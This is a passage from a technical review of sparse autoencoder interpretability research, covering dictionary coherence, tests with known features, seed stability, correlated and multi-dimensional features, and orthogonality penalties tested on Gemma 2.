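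In experiments on artificial data, the range of suitable frequencies was wide when the number of dimensions, d, exceeded √m, where m is the number of features, and narrow otherwise. The researchers expect real models to have a narrow range, but a model with d = 4,096 would need more than 16 million features for that. The artificial features had random directions, so the experiments do not show whether the method would recover a coherent dictionary.

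Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, makes no assumption about how the data arise and asks instead which dictionaries can be optimal. The analysis assumes ideal coefficients with the usual penalty on their sum. For two atoms i and j, where j is sometimes inactive, the condition implies

1 − max(zⱼ)/mean(zⱼ) ≤ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩ ≤ 1 − min(zⱼ)/mean(zⱼ).

The maximum and minimum are taken over inputs on which atom i is inactive, and the mean over all inputs. If two sparse features activate independently, the minimum is 0 and the maximum is usually many times the mean, so every overlap from −1 to 1 is allowed. Strong overlap therefore does not by itself prevent a dictionary from being a stable solution. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and training may still end at a different solution.

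### Tests with a known dictionary

Artificial data let researchers compare the atoms with the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. Earlier tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions.

They trained four types of SAE with the correct number of atoms and the correct sparsity. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom, and Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of different sizes.

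When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they accounted for about 67% of the variance. For example, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK atom. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

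The directions were random, so unusual coherence cannot explain these failures. The task is still hard because, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, finding the right code might be difficult even with the true dictionary. But TopK found the directions, so the data contained enough information to recover them. Three widely used methods missed them, though they reconstructed the activations moderately well.

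Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the coherence directly. They built dictionaries of 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions by adding one shared direction to random ones, so that every pair overlaps by about ρ. They set ρ to 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and made each activation by combining 16 atoms with strengths between 1 and 3. They published results only for ρ = 0 and ρ = 0.9, and reported the variance explained and the share of dead atoms, which are never active, but not how many of the original atoms the SAEs recovered.

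At ρ = 0, all the methods reconstructed the activations about equally well and few atoms died. At ρ = 0.9, a TopK SAE with 16 active atoms left 97.7% of its dictionary dead. The remaining 24 or so atoms could not represent 1,024 features separately. They still explained 47% of the variance, but the shared direction alone accounts for about 41%. It accounts for this much because the total strength of the active features varies between inputs.

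Chaudhry and colleagues propose a different SAE, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients and weakens the sparsity penalty for frequently active atoms. It reduced the share of dead atoms to 40.9% and explained 51% of the variance. The comparison with TopK is somewhat unfair, because they trained TopK without the usual techniques for reviving dead atoms.

The dictionary with ρ = 0.9 closely resembles the construction by Garg and colleagues with λ = 3, in which a shared component leaves the features perfectly readable. Coherence that does not harm a network's linear readouts can therefore cause the SAE meant to measure it to fail. Without results for intermediate values of ρ, it is unclear how much coherence is needed for the SAE to fail.

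### Faults that change the overlaps

Some SAE faults change overlaps in a predictable direction. One is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one atom with several more specific ones. For example, a small SAE may have one atom for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger one has separate atoms for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

Dorrell's condition explains why the general atom disappears. Suppose a specific feature is zero whenever a general one is inactive. Both limits in the inequality then equal 1, so the two atoms would have to point in the same direction, and no optimal dictionary can contain both as separate directions.

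The sparsity penalty causes this splitting. Suppose the network represents a digit in base64 as the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for base64 and one for digits. Two separate atoms need coefficients of 1 each, a total of 2, while a single atom along the sum needs only √2, or about 1.41. If letters in base64 also get such an atom, the two atoms overlap by 0.5 because both contain the base64 direction, even though the network's own features are perpendicular.

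Dorrell also considers the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, where every direction that occurs in the data gets its own atom. The overlaps between atoms are then overlaps between activations, including the effect of any large shared component, rather than overlaps between the features that make up the activations.

In feature absorption, the dictionary still has the general atom, but it stays inactive on some inputs to which it should apply. An SAE may have one atom for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and only the second is active on "lion". The "lion" atom has absorbed the general direction, so it combines a part for starting with L and a part specific to "lion". If the two parts are equally strong, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general atom, even if the underlying features are perpendicular.

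Hedging affects SAEs with too few atoms. If a feature has no atom of its own but often occurs with features that do, their atoms can include part of its direction. Suppose three features are perpendicular to one another and the third has no atom. If the atoms for the first two each add half of the third's unit vector, they overlap by 0.2 after scaling to length one. If one atom adds that half and the other subtracts it, the overlap is −0.2. Overlaps between atoms that do not share a missing feature need not change.

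A wrong sparsity level can raise or lower overlaps. If an SAE may use only one atom when two perpendicular features are active, it can reduce its error by adding an atom for their combination, which overlaps each of the original two by 0.71. If it may use too many atoms, they can overlap less than the network's features do. For example, two perpendicular atoms in the same plane as two features that overlap by 0.8 can reconstruct every non-negative combination of those features. A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would favour the true directions whenever the features occur alone, but a limit that allows two active atoms would not.

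Antipodal pairs of atoms that represent the two ends of one scale push μ close to 1, but they are easier to avoid. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a version of TopK that keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs, so one atom can represent both ends.

Dead atoms mainly distort averages. An atom that dies early stays close to its random starting direction, so it pulls the mean overlap towards the random value. If 80% of atoms are dead, only 4% of pairs consist of two live atoms. The maximum, μ, is less affected, because one pair of similar live atoms is enough to make it large.

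Tang and colleagues show how an SAE can merge two features into one atom while another atom stays dead. In their example, two perpendicular features activate the same atom, which points halfway between them, and a second atom never activates. The loss is half that of an SAE that outputs zero, and giving each feature its own atom would reduce it to zero. But no small change to the active atom lowers the loss, and the dead atom receives no gradient, so training stops there.

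Chaudhry and colleagues showed how much the choice of SAE matters by comparing TopK with their own method on the same activations from real language models. For each atom, they calculated its largest absolute overlap with any other atom.

| Model and approximate number of active atoms | SAE | Dead atoms | 90th percentile of closest overlaps | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 32 | TopK | 13.9% | 0.33 | 0.99 |
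| Pythia 70M, 32 | Adaptive | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | TopK | 88.0% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | Adaptive | 55.4% | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | TopK | 80.3% | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | Adaptive | 39.3% | 0.22 | 0.99 |

The adaptive SAE had a higher 90th percentile than the TopK SAE on Pythia and a lower one on Llama. A difference in coherence between two published dictionaries may therefore come from the SAEs rather than from the models. The adaptive SAE also reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 20% of the variance on Llama with about 32 active atoms, compared with 51% for TopK. Its lower overlaps are therefore not necessarily more accurate.

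### Agreement between training runs

The true features of a language model are unknown, but researchers can check whether two SAEs agree. Nelson and colleagues define identifiability as the requirement that independent runs on unlimited data give nearly the same atoms and coefficients, apart from order and sign. Two runs that disagree cannot both have found the complete set of true features, though runs that agree could still be wrong in the same way.

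Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted an atom as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

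Two dictionaries of 32,768 atoms for Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their atoms, and dictionaries of about 131,000 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The shared fraction fell with more atoms and with more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Atoms without a counterpart are not necessarily mistakes. Some have clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A network might have many more features than an SAE has atoms, in which case each run could find a different selection of real features.

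Some atoms evidently reappear reliably across runs, while others depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of atoms appeared in only one of nine runs. If each run selected its atoms at random from a single list, with every atom having a 42% chance of reappearing in any other run, an atom found in one run would be missing from the other eight only about 1% of the time. Atoms that appeared in every run tended to be active more often.

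Overlap measurements may still be valid even if the dictionary depends on the seed. Two random dictionaries share no atoms, yet the overlaps between atoms within each have almost the same distribution. Overlap statistics for SAEs could likewise be stable even if many individual atoms are not. Comparing the statistics across seeds, and calculating them separately for shared and unshared atoms, would test this.

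One way to increase agreement is to make every atom a weighted average of activations, as *Into the Rabbit Hull* did for DINOv2. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced this restriction for SAEs, along with a relaxed version that allows small deviations. To limit computation, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations.

In 2,000-atom dictionaries for DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, with almost the same reconstruction quality. Coherence (μ) also rose, from 0.73 to 0.97, so part of the high coherence in *Into the Rabbit Hull* may come from the archetypal constraint. The constraint cannot explain all of it, because random vectors of this number and dimension have a μ of only about 0.18, and even the least coherent unconstrained SAE, a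 JumpReLU, reached 0.56.

Stability alone is weak evidence of correctness, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary dictionary would be perfectly stable. Fel and colleagues therefore compared the atoms with an image classifier's class readouts, which are directions the classifier is known to use. In ConvNeXt, the average cosine similarity between each readout and its closest atom was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, with 32,000 atoms each. The improvement is large, but a similarity of 0.56 is still too low to determine the overlaps between the true directions.

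Another test used collages of four known objects to measure how accurately the coefficient of a single atom, compared with a threshold, could detect each object. On DINOv2 activations, accuracy rose from 81% for TopK to 94%. The TopK result is worse than it sounds because the image sets contained between 9 and 20 kinds of objects. If all kinds were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right between 56% and 80% of the time.

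Even a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the coefficients undetermined. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two different encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while activating different atoms. The restricted isometry property would rule this out, but nobody can check it for every set of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the combined atoms of any two observed codes, which is practical to measure.

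They report that learned dictionaries approximately satisfy this weaker condition, so sets of atoms that occur in practice can behave almost like perpendicular vectors even if μ for the whole dictionary is large. The condition makes the coefficients nearly unique for a given dictionary, but it does not show that the network uses that dictionary.

### Random directions that barely move

Researchers often judge SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations and how useful their atoms are. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores require learned directions. They trained some SAEs with atoms fixed at random directions and others whose atoms had to keep a minimum cosine similarity with their random starting directions. The encoders could still learn when to activate each atom.

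The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active atoms in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Concept prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single atom, where guessing would score 0.5. Fact editing measures whether changing coefficients can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Atoms | Variance explained | Concept prediction | Fact editing |
|---|---|---|---|
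| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 with random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 with random start | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

The nearly frozen SAEs were also almost as interpretable as fully trained ones. Another language model described when each atom is active, and its descriptions predicted this with an accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for full training. But no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The fixed directions came closest in concept prediction but did much worse at fact editing. They also carried some information about the activations, since Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance.

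Nearly frozen atoms also have considerable room to learn. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that start. A random atom in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only 0.02 to a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a nearly frozen atom has practically no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature. It can still lean strongly towards one, which may be why fact editing works so much better with nearly frozen atoms than with fixed ones.

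The experiment shows that good scores on these tests do not establish that the atoms' directions are right, so good scores are no reason to trust the overlaps either. Separately, an ordinary JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its atoms were still close to their random starting directions. Its overlaps at that stage would have been close to random whatever the network's features were.

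A dictionary whose overlaps resemble those of random vectors may therefore have inherited them from its initialisation. This could explain the decline in mean overlap with model width that Bangachev and colleagues found, but not why the dictionaries from DINOv2 and several language models were more coherent or less even than random ones. Splitting and absorption could explain those differences, and the comparison with an untrained copy of SmolLM2 does not rule this out, because an untrained model has fewer meaningful features for an SAE to split.

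## Why related features overlap

SAEs can create overlaps that a network does not have, but small networks with known features also learn overlapping directions when their features are related. Most of the artificial features discussed so far were independent. In real text, a passage that mentions December is more likely than others to mention Christmas, and such correlations change which arrangement of directions works best.

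### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU autoencoder on pairs of features that were always active together, but with independent strengths. When two such pairs shared two dimensions, the members of each pair took perpendicular directions. With three pairs there was not enough room for this, so the six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other, 60° apart. Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions.

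A network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features also represented the features within each group in nearly perpendicular directions, so the unavoidable overlap was between the groups. A dictionary can therefore have high mutual coherence even when the features active on a typical input barely interfere.

When the three pairs were active more often, the network began to merge each pair into one direction, which represented the sum of the two features. If strengths are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the sum accounts for 7/8 of a pair's average squared size and the difference for only 1/8. Merging saves a dimension and loses only the difference, but the network can no longer distinguish the two features.

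### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues point out that features can share dimensions without becoming indistinguishable if the data vary in fewer ways than there are features. Suppose that a text mentions "Christmas", "Easter" or neither, and that it mentions "holiday" exactly when it mentions one of the other two. An autoencoder without a ReLU can represent all three words in a plane, using the feature directions as readouts. Each direction has a squared length of 2/3, and the inner products are −1/3 between "Christmas" and "Easter" and +1/3 between "holiday" and each of them. A text with "Christmas" and "holiday" then gives these readings:

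| Reading | From "Christmas" | From "holiday" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christmas | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Easter | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| holiday | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

All three readings are exact. "Christmas" supplies only two thirds of its own reading, and interference from "holiday" supplies the rest. In general, if the data vary in at most d dimensions, the best linear autoencoder makes the interference on feature i equal to

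(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)zᵢ,

which is exactly the part of the feature's value that its own direction leaves out.

The benefit depends on the correlation. If "holiday" appears alone, "Christmas" and "Easter" each get a false reading of 1/3, which a negative bias and a ReLU could remove. The absolute overlaps are all 1/2, as with the three colours in a plane, and reversing the "holiday" direction turns one arrangement into the other. Measures that ignore signs, such as μ, therefore cannot distinguish helpful from harmful interference.

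A network with separate readouts, which can differ from the feature directions, could also exploit the correlation without overlap. It could give "Christmas" and "Easter" perpendicular directions of length one, give "holiday" no direction, and read "holiday" as the sum of the other two. Shi and colleagues propose measuring the benefit of superposition against the best orthogonal representation of the same width. By that standard, overlap gives such a network no benefit in this example. Prieto and colleagues use the feature directions as readouts in all their autoencoder experiments and leave separate readouts to future work.

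### Clusters and circles from word statistics

Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on realistic correlations by training autoencoders on word lists from Wikipedia. Each input recorded which of 10,000 frequent words appeared in a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features were therefore known, and their correlations came from real text.

With 200 dimensions, the directions for related words, such as sports terms or names, formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. If each of the 10,000 words needs a direction of length about 1 to stand out from the interference, the squared lengths add up to about 10,000. Representing only the 200 strongest patterns of correlation reduces this total to 200, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours shared directions.

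The month features formed a circle in calendar order. On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring months overlap by 0.87 and months half a year apart by −1. Despite this overlap, a linear readout accounted for 98% of the variance of the month features. The "Christmas" feature pointed towards "December", so a mention of December raised the reading for "Christmas". When a passage named all twelve months, their contributions to that reading almost cancelled.

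A simpler experiment used data with 12 features whose correlations followed a yearly cycle. An autoencoder with a ReLU arranged the feature directions in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, and in antipodal pairs when it had between six and ten. With 12 dimensions, all the directions were perpendicular. The same correlations can therefore produce quite different overlaps, depending on how many dimensions are available.

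Networks that encode real word lists mix these strategies. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a non-linear one. The reading for "Beatles" depended heavily on context. It was nearly useless when "Beatles" was the only word in the input, but explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages, where the band members' names contributed. The bias and the ReLU suppressed most false readings when those names appeared without "Beatles".

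A network can cluster related features without being able to recover them. Even words with less than 30% of their variance explained lay near related words. The network had apparently learned the topic of such a word, but not enough to identify the word.

The comparison with language models is qualitative. Prieto and colleagues cite clusters and circles that others have found in such models, but they did not measure overlaps in a pretrained one. They found similar shapes in a small transformer they trained to list every word that had appeared so far. That task resembles the autoencoder's, so the result does not show that predicting the next word has the same effect. Their cluster plots also use a projection that preserves neighbourhoods rather than angles, so the plots cannot show how large the overlaps are.

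### Features that need more than one direction

The circle of months may instead be a single two-dimensional feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circular feature is irreducible because each coordinate of a point on a circle restricts the other, whereas latitude and longitude can be split if they vary independently.

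Engels and colleagues looked for such features by grouping SAE atoms with large overlaps and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. They ranked 1,000 groups for GPT-2 by measures of irreducibility, and a circle of weekdays came 9th, the years of the 20th century 15th and a circle of months 28th. They found few other shapes they could interpret, perhaps because such features are rare or because many have more than two dimensions.

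They then tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. In early layers, they moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation, so the plane contained most of the information the model needed about the day.

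Neighbouring months overlap by 0.87, which makes the dictionary highly coherent if the months are twelve separate features. If they are instead twelve values of one feature, the overlap reflects only that January is closer to February than to July. Prieto and colleagues call the first case presence coding, where each direction indicates whether something is present, and the second value coding, where directions represent quantities such as coordinates.

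Value coding can produce overlap without any correlation in the data. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the compass direction from one US city to another, and no pair of cities appeared twice. A linear readout trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The full network was 98% accurate. Keeping only the directions in its representation that encoded these coordinates gave 93% accuracy, and removing them gave 22%. Nearby cities had similar coordinates because the task required it, not because they occurred together.

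For weekdays in language models, the interventions favour value coding. Mistral 7B used the angle on the circle to determine the day, and its activations for "very late on Monday" were closer to Tuesday than those for "very early on Monday". Co-occurrence could still contribute. But since a single word is never both "Monday" and "Tuesday", correlations within a passage can explain the overlap only if the activations at that word also carry information about the surrounding text, or if the model represents the two days similarly because similar text follows them.

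### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity with many more values, the number of characters so far in the current line of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, tracks this count to predict when a line will end in text with a fixed line width.

Researchers averaged a model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150 within a line. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Removing this subspace greatly increased the prediction loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Replacing an activation's component in this subspace with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

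Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. A single line would use only one, but distinguishing neighbouring counts would then require very long vectors or very small gaps between them. The curve is a compromise between the two, and its overlaps follow a pattern called ringing, in which nearby counts overlap positively, more distant ones negatively, and still more distant ones positively again.

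Ringing, an alternating pattern of overlaps between distant counts, occurs because the representation has too few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues started with an ideal set of 150 unit vectors on a closed loop, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Ringing appeared when they compressed the set into the five dimensions that best preserved these similarities. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points in six dimensions, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling all others. The overlaps between distant counts are therefore a side effect of compression, unlike those between neighbours, which reflect a necessary similarity.

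By contrast, the model represents two separate quantities, the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word, in nearly perpendicular subspaces near its output. A single linear threshold can therefore separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, such a threshold separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

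### Overlap between atoms on the same shape

Gurnee and colleagues used a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Its dictionary represented the curve with ten atoms, each responding to a range of counts, with two or three active at a time. Atoms that tile a curve this way necessarily have large overlaps. If n atoms are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours overlap by cos(360°/n), which is 0.81 for n = 10 and 0.98 for n = 30.

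The usual sparsity penalty encourages this crowding. If n atoms are spaced evenly around a unit circle, a point on the circle halfway between two neighbours needs coefficients that add up to 1/cos(180°/n). That sum is 1.41 with four atoms, 1.05 with ten and 1.006 with thirty, so adding atoms lowers the penalty while raising the overlap. Engels and colleagues confirmed the pattern on artificial data. When they trained an SAE with ten atoms on points from a single circle, the atoms spread around the circle. When they used two circles in perpendicular planes, almost every active atom lay in one plane or the other.

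A list of pairwise overlaps would make the second dictionary look highly coherent, although the two features are perpendicular. Coherence between subspaces avoids this problem. For two features with subspaces U and V, it is

max |⟨u, v⟩| over all unit vectors u in U and v in V,

which is the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces. Engels and colleagues call two subspaces δ-orthogonal if this value is at most δ. The largest value over all pairs of features, often called block coherence, equals μ when every feature has one dimension. It is 0 for the two circles, however many atoms cover them.

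The coherence expected by chance rises with the dimension of the features, because larger subspaces contain more directions to compare. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute overlap of about 0.012. The average coherence is about 0.028 for two random planes and roughly 0.06 for two random six-dimensional subspaces. A six-dimensional feature is therefore not unusually coherent merely because its coherence exceeds the baseline for single directions.

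Multi-dimensional features also use up space faster. For features with r dimensions, a construction by Engels and colleagues fits a number of δ-orthogonal subspaces that grows as

(1/r) exp(Cdδ²/r²),

where C is a constant. Growth is still exponential in d, but for planes the exponent is only a quarter of its value for single directions. This is a guaranteed minimum, and better arrangements may exist.

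Two groups of atoms can span highly coherent subspaces even when the overlaps between atoms in different groups are small. Suppose one group contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.99, 0.14, 0), and the other contains only (0, 1, 0). The largest overlap between atoms in different groups is 0.14, but the first two atoms span a plane that contains the third, so the coherence between the subspaces is 1. Overlaps can suggest which atoms to group together, but researchers still have to measure the angles between the resulting subspaces.

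### Activations as sums of mixtures

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues propose describing activations with points instead of directions. Under their Minkowski representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few typical points, called archetypes, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The activation for a patch showing a rabbit might combine one mixture for the kind of animal, another for its position and a third for its distance from the camera. The hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, the set formed by adding every point of one set to every point of another.

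The idea comes from how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors from different positions, and the layer adds up its heads' outputs. This proves that an attention layer's output has the proposed form. A transformer's activations also include the outputs of its MLP layers, so the argument does not establish whether the activations as a whole have that form.

Fel and colleagues made three preliminary observations about DINOv2, the image model whose SAE atoms included clusters and antipodal pairs. Straight lines between activations soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring activations stayed close to it. About ten archetypes per image reconstructed the image's patches better than the SAE did. The archetypes' weights formed groups that tended to be active together.

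None of these observations is decisive. A path through real activations stays near the data almost by definition. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex, so a straight line between two activations should stay inside it unless the two inputs use different sets of archetypes, which the hypothesis allows. The reconstruction test gave the archetypes an advantage because they were fitted to each image, while the SAE dictionary was shared by all images.

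The hypothesis also makes no definite prediction about overlap. Suppose one mixture has the archetypes (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and another, always present, has (0, 1) and (0, −1). Adding (0, 5) to both archetypes of the first mixture and subtracting it from both archetypes of the second leaves every sum unchanged, but raises the overlap between the first mixture's archetypes from −1 to 0.92. Fel and colleagues prove more generally that activations alone do not determine the mixtures, and suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to recover them.

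### Nearly perpendicular directions for changes in meaning

Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, make a prediction that sounds closer to classical incoherence. Their Invariant Atom Hypothesis is that small changes in a sentence's meaning move its activations along a few directions from a nearly perpendicular set, while paraphrasing the sentence has little effect along those directions. They learned 256 such directions in each of seven language models, using 1,400 sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 changes of meaning. Their method represents each change with at most 32 of the directions.

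On new variants of the same sentences, the directions responded more strongly to changes of meaning than to paraphrases. The ratio of the first response to the second ranged from 1.05 to 2.05 across the models and was below 1 for random directions. Subtracting a change's contribution along its active directions moved the model's predictions towards those for the original sentence, while subtracting along control directions had almost no effect.

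These results suggest that the directions carry meaning, but their near-orthogonality is not evidence about the models, because training started from perpendicular directions and penalised overlap between them. Any 256-dimensional subspace has a perpendicular basis, so the penalty need not conflict with the data. The frame is also local only in a limited sense, since the method rescales the same 256 directions for each sentence without rotating them. Showing that the models themselves tend toward perpendicular directions would require a frame trained from a random start without the penalty.

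Separate training runs produced only partly similar directions. When Ahtesham and Zhong matched the directions from different runs, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity between 0.66 and 0.77, even though all runs for a model started from the same directions.

### Which predictions have been tested

The explanations disagree most about features that are often active together.

| Explanation | Related features | Unrelated features | Evidence on overlap |
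|---|---|---|---|
| Local perpendicular bases | Nearly perpendicular if they occur together and there is room | May overlap, since they rarely interfere | Small autoencoders |
| Helpful interference | Positive overlap if they occur together and dimensions are scarce or weight decay is strong | Small overlap, or interference that a ReLU can remove | Autoencoders trained on artificial data and real word lists; only similar shapes in pretrained models |
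| Multi-dimensional features | Large overlaps between values of the same feature | Nearly perpendicular subspaces | Circles and curves in several language models; few measurements between subspaces |
| Minkowski hypothesis | Not determined | Not determined | None; the tests concern the shape of the activations |
| Invariant atoms | Nearly perpendicular directions for changes in meaning | The same | None that is independent of the training penalty |

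Existing measurements of pretrained models do not distinguish between the first two explanations. The weak link between co-activation and overlap in DINOv2 may come from the SAE rather than the model. Similarity of meaning is also a poor substitute for co-occurrence. For example, "Monday" and "Tuesday" are similar but cannot both be the current word. "December" and "Christmas" occur together but are not alternatives to each other.

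A more direct test would compare the signed overlaps of feature pairs that are equally similar in meaning but co-occur at different rates. Changing the overlaps would provide stronger evidence. If interference between related features helps a network, forcing their directions apart should make its predictions worse, unless its readouts can compensate.

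## What happens when features are made more orthogonal

So far, researchers have made feature directions more orthogonal mainly in SAE dictionaries, usually to edit one feature of a model without disturbing the rest. Some leave the language model unchanged, so only the description of its activations differs. Others also adapt the model to the new dictionary, so its readouts can compensate.

### How overlap spreads an edit

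*Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) derives a limit on the side effects of an edit. If the activations are h = Az and the model reads each feature i along its own direction aᵢ, then raising feature j by δ also changes the reading of every other feature i by δ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. The sum of the squares of these unwanted changes, averaged over j, is δ²(m − 1)q, where m is the number of features and q is the mean squared overlap between their directions.

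The k features that were already active interfere with each other too. If they are a random selection, with values of mean 0 and variance σ², this adds kσ²(m − 1)q. A matrix W followed by a softmax turns the readings into probabilities for the possible outputs. Compared with a model that reads every feature perfectly, the squared error in these probabilities is on average at most

½‖W‖²(m − 1)q(kσ² + δ²),

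where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector.

The main experiment uses 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions. At these sizes, (m − 1)q is 28.4 for random vectors and at least 27.4 for any dictionary, so making atoms more incoherent than random vectors can lower the bound by at most 3.5%. The bound can fall further only if the dictionary starts out more coherent than random vectors, as extracted dictionaries usually do.

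The bound is also very loose. With ‖W‖ = 1 and the experiment's edit strength of 200, it exceeds 500,000, although the squared distance between two probability distributions can never be more than 2. In a simulation with 12 features in eight dimensions, less overlap reduced the error. But the dictionary with the lowest mean squared overlap, 0.071, contained pairs that overlap by 0.81, so the simulation supports a link between the error and the mean squared overlap, not the maximum overlap μ.

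If feature i is read with a separate direction bᵢ instead of its own atom aᵢ, the spillover from feature j depends on ⟨bᵢ, aⱼ⟩ rather than ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩. SAEs seem to benefit from this. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that, in SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts, atoms with close neighbours tended to have encoder directions that differed more from their decoder directions. Overlaps between atoms may therefore overstate how much one feature disturbs the reading of another.

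### Adapting Gemma to a penalised dictionary

Miller and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They started from an existing TopK SAE with 65,536 atoms, allowed 20 to be active at once, and trained it further on mathematical word problems. They added a penalty to the reconstruction error, equal to λ times the sum of squared inner products between atoms, and compared λ values of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Each training step applied the penalty to a random subset of 1,024 atoms, so any given pair was penalized about once every 4,096 steps.

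They then froze the decoder and inserted the SAE after layer 13, so that everything the later layers received passed through it. With the SAE in place, they trained the encoder and small changes to Gemma's attention matrices on the same word problems.

The sum of squared inner products fell steadily as λ increased. It was highest without a penalty, and Miller and colleagues conclude from this that features do not tend towards orthogonality by themselves. But any penalty that works would produce this ordering. A comparison with random vectors would be more informative. For 1,024 random unit vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the sum is about 227. The penalty also acts on inner products rather than angles, so unless training kept the atoms at length one, shorter atoms would also lower the sum.

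*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes the opposite, that sparsity alone drives atoms towards approximate orthogonality. It measures overlaps with the inner product uᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹v, which amounts to whitening the dictionary, so part of the orthogonality comes from the measure. The two results do not contradict each other, and neither shows whether the model's own features are incoherent.

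On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the four adapted models did about equally well, with perhaps a slight improvement for stronger penalties. Descriptions of the atoms were also about equally accurate. So Gemma can use a dictionary with more orthogonal atoms without losing accuracy on this task.

To test edits, Miller and colleagues found 12 atoms that represent male first names and selected 30 word problems about a man or boy. Whenever the atom for the original name became active, they set it to zero and added the atom for another name at strength 200. Trying every ordered pair of names in every problem gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 examples. All four models dropped the old name almost every time. The new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the edited problems did not differ significantly.

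The new atom does not always appear in the output as its label suggests. Replacing the "Mike" atom with one for aquariums led the model to write about "Aquaman", though it still solved the problem.

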